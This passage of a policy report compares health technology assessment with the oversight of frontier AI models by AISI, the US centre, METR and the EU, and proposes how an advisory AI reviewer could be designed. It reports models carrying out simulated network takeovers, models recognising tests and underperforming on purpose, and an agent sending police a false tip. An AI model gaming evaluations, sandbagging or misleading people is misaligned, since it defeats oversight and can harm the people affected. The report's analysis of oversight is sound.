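The high-feasibility group consists mostly of things NICE already does in some form. The proposals that deal directly with a changing product rank lower. NICE can't tie its advice to a version and configuration until companies describe them in enough detail, yet Hill and colleagues put the full description in the last group because there is no agreed standard for writing one. A simpler description, perhaps one page stating the version, the permitted tasks and who checks the output, would avoid much of this problem, and would have been enough to establish which version of Rayvolve NICE was recommending.

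The conditional recommendations include rules for stopping. NICE would say in advance what happens if the regulator withdraws approval, a company fails to carry out the agreed monitoring, or hospitals use the product outside the agreed conditions. Hospitals would also need contracts that let them switch the product off.

### What reviews of methods found missing

Other researchers had already examined whether existing HTA methods suit AI. According to Hill and colleagues, a 2024 scoping review by Farah and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* found that AI devices are hard to assess in practice because they are complex, need a lot of data and lack transparency. Citing that review and work by Boverhof and colleagues, Hill and colleagues also report that standard frameworks do not adequately cover products that keep learning, whether users can understand an output, connections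 with other systems, or effects on the organisation.

Di Bidino and colleagues (2024) surveyed 46 experts in two rounds about topics in the European HTA Core Model and 20 others taken from the literature. The experts judged 14 of the 20 additional topics critical, which suggests that the Core Model leaves out much that matters for AI. Data bias and model accuracy were among the topics they rated most highly, and nearly all of them considered accuracy critical. Accuracy matters, but assessors who put it first could still have expected too much of the software in the lung cancer trial.

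Missing information is a more basic problem than missing topics. Hill and colleagues report that in a British survey of generative AI products in development, many developers did not name the model they used. Adding questions will not help if companies don't answer them. Companies and assessors also face a growing number of competing AI frameworks and may disagree about which one applies. A single short checklist would probably help more than another framework.

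### The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee

The FDA gets advice on AI from a committee that considers whole categories of product. The Digital Health Advisory Committee, announced in October 2023, advises on matters such as AI, virtual reality and remote monitoring. As with the FDA's drug committees, its advice does not bind the agency.

The committee's first meeting, in November 2024, dealt with medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked it what evidence to require before such a device goes on sale, how to control the risks, and how to monitor performance afterwards. Generative AI is hard to test because the same question can produce different answers, and no company can check every question a patient might ask.

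The second meeting, in November 2025, concerned generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked the members to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression who doesn't want to see a therapist. It then asked what would be different if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription, or if it diagnosed depression itself. Each change keeps the technology much the same but gives the user less contact with a clinician. Hill and colleagues would use changes of this kind to trigger a review. The FDA was asking about them before any such product had reached the market.

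Researchers have calculated how often the FDA follows its drug committees, but they cannot do so for this committee because it discussed general questions and did not vote on a product. Any influence it had would appear in the FDA's later guidance and in the evidence the agency demands from companies. The FDA regulates a chatbot as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness, but a general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical use normally falls outside those rules, even if many people talk to it about their depression.

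## Who reviews new general-purpose AI models without power to stop them?

General-purpose models mostly fall outside medical review. As of late 2026, a British government institute, an American government centre and a few private organisations test the most capable ones, often before release. These reviewers need the developer's consent to see an unreleased model, and none can stop a release. The European Commission has stronger powers, but it does not approve models in advance either.

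### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. According to its website, AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister, whereas NICE has its own statute and board. AISI is well funded for its field. The American centre that does similar work gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million.

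Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews new models but cannot compel a company to share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It relies on developers' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation. The institute isn't asking for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, AISI (2026) wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards. Because developers share their models voluntarily, AISI has an obvious reason not to sound like a regulator.

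AISI has achieved a lot by relying on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to have a larger role, report that its tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, that other national institutes use its testing software, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The count of vulnerabilities comes from the annual report of AISI's own department and does not show how serious they were or how many the developers fixed.

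When the government launched AISI, it said the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for developers' release decisions. AISI therefore does assessment and mostly leaves appraisal and decision to others. It goes further when it advises ministers about AI in general. On 29 November 2026 it sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told Burnham that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

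Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But he only asked the companies to be transparent and work with AISI, and offered them its help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI's general advice reached the head of government and the public within about a day, but its access to the next model still depended on the company that made it.

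### What one review does

AISI publishes some of its evaluations in detail, and those of hacking skill are the easiest to follow. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network involves 32 steps, from first exploring it to gaining full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed the attack.

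AISI cautioned that the result did not show that the model could break into a well-defended organisation. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. Three successes in ten attempts showed that the model could succeed, but gave only a very rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

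AISI then built harder networks, and in December it published results from the hardest so far, called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. AISI gave the models a starting computer with network access but no valid login, and told them to gain control of the systems in the research division. It planted no weakness for them to find, and they had to work out everything else themselves.

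Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The success rate excludes any runs that broke off early.

AISI listed many reasons for caution:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice an attack and respond.
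- One of the protections built into Windows was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment, so it was unlike those of most organisations.
- A mistake in the set-up of a router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

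The router mistake is the most awkward problem, because the models solved an easier task than the one AISI had designed. Some other considerations suggest the test may have understated what the models can do. AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

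Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the results show that the two new models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview. That is probably right, but the published scores can't be compared directly because the April and December tests used different networks, one weakly defended and one hardened. The fair comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted the same network as the new models and failed.

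The practical advice with the December result was for possible victims. Haigh urged organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix known weaknesses within hours instead of days, and practise their response to an attack. The evaluation is useful to them whether or not OpenAI takes notice of it. Its value for a decision about release is less clear, since OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra about three months before the public saw these figures.

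### Why a test may not predict use

AISI switches off a model's safeguards to find out what the model can do. Customers get the version with the safeguards on, which will refuse many requests for help with an attack. The Zero Energy result therefore describes something close to the worst case, in which somebody gets past the safeguards or obtains a copy of the model without them. Reviewers need a separate test to find out how easily people can get past the safeguards.

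A test can also make a model look safer than it is, because reviewers make few attempts and attackers can make many. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a reviewer who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. At $168 an attempt, as in the December test, that would cost about $17,000.

The Zero Energy runs also had no human attacker, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help one. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from using a model "uplift". Measuring it directly takes something like a clinical trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. The result again depends on what other help the second group may use. Such a trial needs volunteers and often weeks of work, so it is hard to fit into the last days before a release. The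 American centre published draft guidance on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and will take comments until 22 February 2027.

Tests become harder to score when a model acts as an "agent", carrying out a long series of steps on its own. In Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a fuller Spanish version of the Associated Press story, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight, so reviewers may miss a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor adds that no standard process exists yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in a case this simple. Reading every step takes much more work, and a 42-hour run produces a very long record.

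Reviewers of AI models also face a difficulty with no close parallel in medicine, because a model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people in the study. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests.

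Researchers have found that some models behave better when they take a situation for a test. This weakens tests of conduct in particular, such as whether a model will deceive its user or go beyond its instructions. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. But a failure is harder to interpret, since experiments have also shown that a model can do badly on purpose when a good result would count against it. Nobody has good figures on how often this happens in real reviews. For now, it is sensible for a reviewer to trust evidence that a model can do something dangerous more than evidence that it can't or won't.

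Developers also keep changing their models after the tests, as medical assessors have found with hospital software. They may give a model new tools or more time to work, and either can change what it can do. AISI raised the opposite problem in its October post, writing that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is being developed. If a developer's staff and automated systems already use a powerful model internally, a review just before public release comes too late to address some of the risks.

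### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US government's testing body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

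In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, which takes the number from the Commerce Department. Meta is not among the five companies, though the article describes them as every major American developer of frontier models.

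These agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but Congress had passed none of them by May. Its tests can still lead to changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two weaknesses in one of its products and that the company had fixed them within one business day. A developer has good reason to accept advice like this, because the fix was quick and did not hold up sales. The example does not show how a company would respond if the centre advised a six-month delay.

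The centre's trouble in 2026 has come mainly from its own government. In April the White House pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was to last while the government carried out an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. The newspaper cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, but the centre's silence since then supports its account. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, argued for preserving the centre's role.

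The order led to a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House finalised it by early August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 10 September CBS News reported that it was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which tests the government was inviting developers to take or what result would worry it.

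According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the news site The Information reported on 12 October a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. The AP also found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, three months after the White House completed the framework that the order called for.

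Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. That is a reason to leave out technical details, but not to withhold which models the centre tested or how they compared. AISI has shown with Zero Energy that a government can publish that much.

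The centre still publishes general advice on how to test models, such as its November draft on uplift, but it apparently no longer publishes what it finds when it tests a particular one. General advice is less likely to embarrass anyone. None of this required a vote in Congress, just as a secretary could replace the American health advisers without one. The centre is even easier to silence than they were, because no law requires its advice before any decision is made.

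### Seventeen days without early access

AISI's access also depended on the White House. In September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to protect American systems against a new model before foreign partners received it.

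Anthropic appears to have complied. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the company did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as available only to some American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and still saw a range of models representing the industry's main advances.

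On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the request, on 24 September, to the first report of its reversal, on 11 October. It may have lasted longer, because de Zoete had written his letter before the request became public, and an American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

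When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. British legislation would only partly help. Parliament could require a company to submit a model before selling it in the United Kingdom, but the company might obey its own government first and sell in Britain later.

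### Outside evaluators and embedded ones

Private organisations also test models. METR, an American non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the tasks to models, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Companies such as Apollo Research, in Britain, do related work. Their access depends on agreements with each developer, and the terms can affect what they publish. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve it, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

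In September 2026 both leading developers promised to work more closely with outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" and committed to embedding evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, as ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead of receiving a finished model for a short period. That would suit the problem AISI describes, because the evaluator could see how the company uses a model before releasing it.

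Such promises leave the developers in control. The companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their assessments, according to an article in Independent en Español. An evaluator who works in a company's offices every day may come to see its problems as the staff do. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asks in the same article what role government testing has if the largest companies are encouraged to set up their own systems or hire evaluators.

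Amodei's November essay, a sequel to the first, went beyond voluntary promises and proposed principles for AI legislation that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The Trump administration prefers self-regulation. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed an accord that Trump called morally binding. They agreed to set up internal teams to track what their models can do, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. They have since promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The committee will judge whether the companies keep to the accord. Unlike many voluntary promises, these have deadlines, but a developer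 that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

### Security first

Both governments narrowed the work of their institutes in 2025. In February, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the American centre changed its name in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the move as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the centre still mainly tested for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 covers only cyberattacks.

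These priorities are reasonable. A model that helps someone cause an epidemic or shut down a hospital network could do irreversible harm, and governments have secret knowledge about such threats that private testers lack. Security tests also have clear outcomes and fit into the short time before a release. AI testers, like health technology assessors, tend to keep the questions that suit their available methods.

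Effects on jobs are much harder to test in advance because they depend on what employers do with a model over months or years, which no laboratory test can reproduce. Effects on users, such as dependence on a chatbot or worse mental health, fall somewhere in between. A developer could follow volunteers for several weeks before a release, but would miss harms that take longer to appear.

Reviewers could, by contrast, test for some kinds of bias in an afternoon. They could give a model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether its ratings change. The British institute stopped concentrating on bias because of a political choice by the government, which said so publicly, and not for lack of time or a method.

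AISI still studies some social questions. It ran large experiments on how AI models persuade people and published them in *Science*. This research informs policy in general but does not involve checking each new model before people use it. In the United States, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background, according to Independent en Español.

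The same article mentions an AI agent that recently sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Doing so required no hacking or knowledge of chemistry. A review limited to cyberattacks and weapons could find no problem with such a system, even though its false tips might lead police to question an innocent person.

Voluntary review also misses developers who don't take part. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards users can remove. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both models come from Chinese companies outside the American agreements, so AISI may first see such a model when everyone else does. If a developer delays a closed model because of a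 bad review, defenders might therefore gain only a few months before a similar open model appears.

### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

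Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of some open models have lighter duties. The law is stricter for models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

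The Commission works through its AI Office, and its powers go well beyond those of AISI:

- It can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
- If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.
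- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access.

If the White House asked a company to keep a model from the Commission, the company would face a fine for agreeing. If a company kept a model from AISI, AISI could only write to a parliamentary committee about it. European law requires approval before a medicine is released, but the AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before a model is released. A developer does its own tests, releases the model, and may hear from the Commission later. A company can also hold a model back from Europe, which leaves European buyers waiting and gives the Commission little to act on.

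The Act's definition of systemic risk goes beyond security to cover harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The voluntary code of practice that many developers follow to show compliance concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. The American centre does not test for manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, but the code does not require every signatory to assess effects on jobs or everyday bias.

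A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office on how to evaluate models and which ones carry systemic risk. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it should count as a model with systemic risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its facts and reasons. The panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, but it cannot demand them itself, order an evaluation or restrict a model.

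The panel therefore only advises an authority that can act, as IQWiG does in Germany, but the panel's advice carries less legal weight than IQWiG's. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. An alert still gives the Commission a legal ground to evaluate a model, while an opinion from AISI gives nobody such a ground.

| Reviewer | Basis | Access to unreleased models | Main subjects | What the public sees | Power over release |
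|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, United Kingdom | Directorate of a ministry | Voluntary; interrupted in autumn 2026 | Cyberattacks and other serious risks; some research on persuasion | Selected evaluations, with caveats | None |
| CAISSI, United States | Part of NIST; no statute of its own | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Guidance on method; reports on models stopped | None |
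| METR and similar organisations | Private | By agreement with each developer | Mainly what models can do on their own | Reports, sometimes subject to the developer's approval | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary promise by companies | Developers decide | Companies' internal controls | Not settled | None |
| European Commission | AI Act | Can demand access, but has no approval step before release | Systemic risk, including manipulation | Depends on the case | Can restrict, withdraw or recall in the EU |
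| EU scientific panel | AI Act | Through the Commission | Systemic risk | Depends on the case | None; can send alerts |

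## How could an advisory AI reviewer be designed so that its advice counts?

A reviewer of AI models could borrow many methods from health technology assessment (HTA), but not the conditions that make HTA advice influential. A medicine needs a regulator's approval before the assessment and a payer's agreement to fund it afterwards, while a general-purpose model usually reaches the public without needing either.

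Health technology assessment bodies judge whether a product that is already acceptably safe improves on current care. Without a regulator to judge safety first, AI reviewers mostly judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In medicine, a regulator makes that judgment and can refuse approval, but AI reviewers can only advise.

Without a payer, nobody who receives the advice gains from bad news, and the harm from ignoring it falls on other people. A payer that funds a poor drug wastes its own budget and can stop funding it the next year. If a developer ignores a warning that its model is good at breaking into networks, most of the damage will fall on companies and hospitals that never bought the model.

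The comparison works better when a health service buys a licence for a model, because the service is then an ordinary payer and can use HTA methods with little change. The reviewer needs substitutes for the missing regulator and payer when a model is released to the general public.

### Four conditions for advice without a veto

Advice can work without a veto if four conditions hold:

1. The reviewer can examine the product before release.
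2. The findings arrive while the decision is still open.
3. Someone who receives the findings can act on them and pays a price for ignoring them.
4. If the advice is wrong, or nobody follows it, people can notice the harm and undo it.

HTA meets these conditions fairly well in countries where companies must file evidence and payers wait for the report. Each condition holds only in part for general-purpose models.

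| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Britain and the United States, by agreement; the European Commission can demand access | Developers outside the agreements; AISI's access to some models in autumn 2026 |
| Findings in time | Developers can fix weaknesses that testers report privately | The public saw AISI's hardest hacking test of GPT-6 Astra three months after the release began |
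| A recipient who can act and pays for ignoring advice | The European Commission can fine developers and restrict models, though it need not act on its experts' alerts | Elsewhere, the developer is usually the only one who can act, and it loses little by doing nothing |
| Harm that people can notice and undo | Models that run on the developer's own computers, which it can alter or switch off | Models that anyone can download; epidemics; attacks whose victims never learn that a model helped |

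In the United States, Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the White House's voluntary hacking tests, asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the criteria for choosing these models are classified. Thirty days is enough for automated hacking tests, but not for a trial that has to recruit hundreds of volunteers.

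Even a developer that wants to follow advice may not have settled who must act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. The scores measure only written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its score.

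Vague wording also weakens the law. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its published policy, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that promised only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise. The maximum fine per violation is also about 1% of the $100 million or more that training a leading model cost in 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing such models.

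### A reactor committee whose advice the law requires

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a long-standing example of required advice in the American nuclear industry. Congress established it in 1957, and it advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. The NRC appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms, according to Justia's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* (2017).

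The committee cannot refuse a licence, but the Atomic Energy Act requires it to review every application for a commercial reactor, and its report becomes public except for classified material. So the NRC cannot avoid an awkward opinion by not asking for one, as the FDA can with its drug committees. If the NRC issued a licence without the report, an opponent could probably challenge the licence in court, much as paediatricians went to court when the CDC bypassed its vaccine advisers.

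The committee also had something close to a duty to respond, a rule that whoever receives advice must follow it or publish reasons for not doing so. The idea came up after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, when a presidential commission recommended giving the committee a bigger part in making safety rules. In comments now in the NRC's archive, the committee proposed that the agency answer its recommendations publicly within a reasonable time, such as 30 days. The commissioners approved a version of this three to one in 1981, according to an NRC transcript. Victor Gilinsky voted against the part that required a reply.

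The NRC's final text, *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, required the agency to answer in writing within 90 days whenever the committee recommended a new safety rule. The agency had to state whether it would carry out, study or defer the recommendation, give reasons if it declined or deferred, and publish both the recommendation and its answer. This duty applied only to proposals for new rules, not to advice on a particular reactor.

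In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It told the NRC to cut the staff and functions of its reactor safety advisory committee to "the minimum necessary" to meet the committee's legal obligations, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The committee could still review new reactors and proposed safety standards, which the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes as its minimum functions under the Act.

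The NRC withdrew the rest in a rule published on 17 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule ends the committee's right to a reply within 90 days and its review of the agency's safety research every three years. It also ends the requirement in eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* to send the committee every licence renewal application. The committee's reviews will not cover subjects such as physical security and emergency planning outside the plant. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

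NRC chairman Ho Nieh and committee chairman Greg Halnon both welcomed the change. Nieh said it would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and Halnon said it reflected the committee's mission, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Halnon's support is weaker evidence because the NRC appoints the committee. Senators had been less sure, asking in a September letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026) whether the NRC had considered the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight, and what part the advisory committee had played in them.

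The provisions that Congress had written into law survived the order, but the right to a reply existed only in the agency's own rules, so the agency could remove it. Any duty to respond to an AI reviewer should therefore be in a statute, though even that is no guarantee. According to Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026), the House passed a bill in November that would change the committee's role. If the Senate agrees, the committee will review licence applications only when the NRC decides that it should.

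The reactor committee is also a limited model because, although it has no veto, it advises the NRC, which can stop a company from running a reactor by refusing a licence. The committee's history supports requiring advice to a regulator, but it is much weaker evidence that a company will follow advice when no regulator has that power.

### Submission and scope

An AI reviewer needs a right to see the model. The law could require developers to submit any model above a set level of capability or computing power a fixed number of days before release. The developer would submit the model with and without its safeguards, a description of the tools and instructions that come with it, and the results of its own tests. The review period would start only when the submission was complete, so that a developer could not send half the material and let the time run out.

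Companies also use models internally before selling them, so the obligation should cover extensive internal use as well as public release. Internal use is harder to regulate, because outsiders may not know the model exists. The reviewer would have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers and penalties for concealment.

The reviewer would then publish its scope, including an annotated list of unanswered questions like the one an HTA agency could add to its reports. The NRC's new rule at least makes clear that physical security is outside the reactor committee's reviews. The scope of an AI review would probably leave out the model's effects on jobs, which ministers could ask an economic institute to study.

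The reviewer should decide which submissions need a full examination. If the recipient of the advice decides, it could spare an awkward product from full examination by labelling it routine. A minor update might get a two-day check, while a model with new hacking capabilities would get the full review period. The advice would apply only to the version and set-up that the reviewer tested, and would list the changes that reopen the review.

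### Publication and the duty to respond

The reviewer should have to publish on a fixed date, even if the developer dislikes the findings or some of the work is incomplete. The report would list any unfinished tests as unfinished. If the developer released the model early, the reviewer would publish what it had that day. Details that would help an attacker could go into a confidential annex for the developer and the security agencies. The Atomic Energy Act has a similar exception, which covers only classified material and does not allow findings to be withheld because they are embarrassing.

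The duty to respond would work best if the reviewer numbered its recommendations and the developer had to answer yes, partly or no to each one before release. The developer would state what it will do and by when if the answer is yes, and give its reasons and any evidence if the answer is no. A named executive would sign the reply, and the reviewer would publish it beside the report. If a recommendation concerned a ministry or regulator, that body would have to reply on the same terms.

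The developer could legally reject every recommendation. It would be penalized only for failing to reply, making false statements, or abandoning a commitment without publishing the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety policies over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A public log of changes would not stop a company from weakening its policy, but it would let customers see the change.

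Companies will be tempted to reply that they take safety seriously and have carefully considered the findings. The EU's duty of "due consideration" leaves room for much the same answer from member states. The reviewer could discourage this by adding a short note on whether each reply deals with the finding. If somebody later suffers harm of the kind the reviewer described, the company's recorded reasons will show that it knew about the risk and why it went ahead, which would matter to a court, an insurer or a parliamentary committee.

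Nobody has measured how much a duty to respond changes decisions. Germany's Federal Joint Committee publishes its reasons and still departs from IQWiG's advice in many contested cases, so the duty can't be relied on to make companies follow advice. It discourages a company from ignoring advice by making it explain itself, but the effect will be small if the company's customers don't read the explanation.

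### Buyers and insurers

Governments can make the advice harder to ignore by acting as customers. A public hospital or ministry could buy access only to models that have a current review and a published reply. Governments would then act somewhat like the payer in HTA, but only for the part of the market they buy.

To qualify for contracts, a developer should have to submit its model and reply to the findings, but the findings should not have to be favourable. If a company automatically lost its contracts after a bad report, it would have a strong reason to attack the reviewer. A government in a dispute with a developer would also have reason to press the reviewer for a bad report. Individual buyers could still read the findings and refuse to buy.

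Insurers that cover businesses against cyberattacks or liability could ask which model a customer uses, whether the review covers that version, and how the developer responded to it. They could charge more or refuse cover if the answers were poor. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few records of losses from AI. At first they might exclude AI altogether, which would give developers no reason to prefer good reviews to bad ones.

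In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a stronger incentive than government contracts, which a company could do without. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies make them, so governments could let a developer accumulate that many only if it accepted oversight. But a government that controlled the chips could also use them to impose conditions unrelated to safety. Belfield adds that the scheme would be much less effective if developers found ways to make leading models with far less computing power.

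### Money and appointments

A statutory levy on developers could fund the reviewer, like the levy on care that funds IQWiG. Each company would pay based on its size, not per review, so the reviewer would not depend on repeat business. Members could serve single, staggered terms, with parliament and scientific academies sharing the appointments. A government would then need several years to replace a majority.

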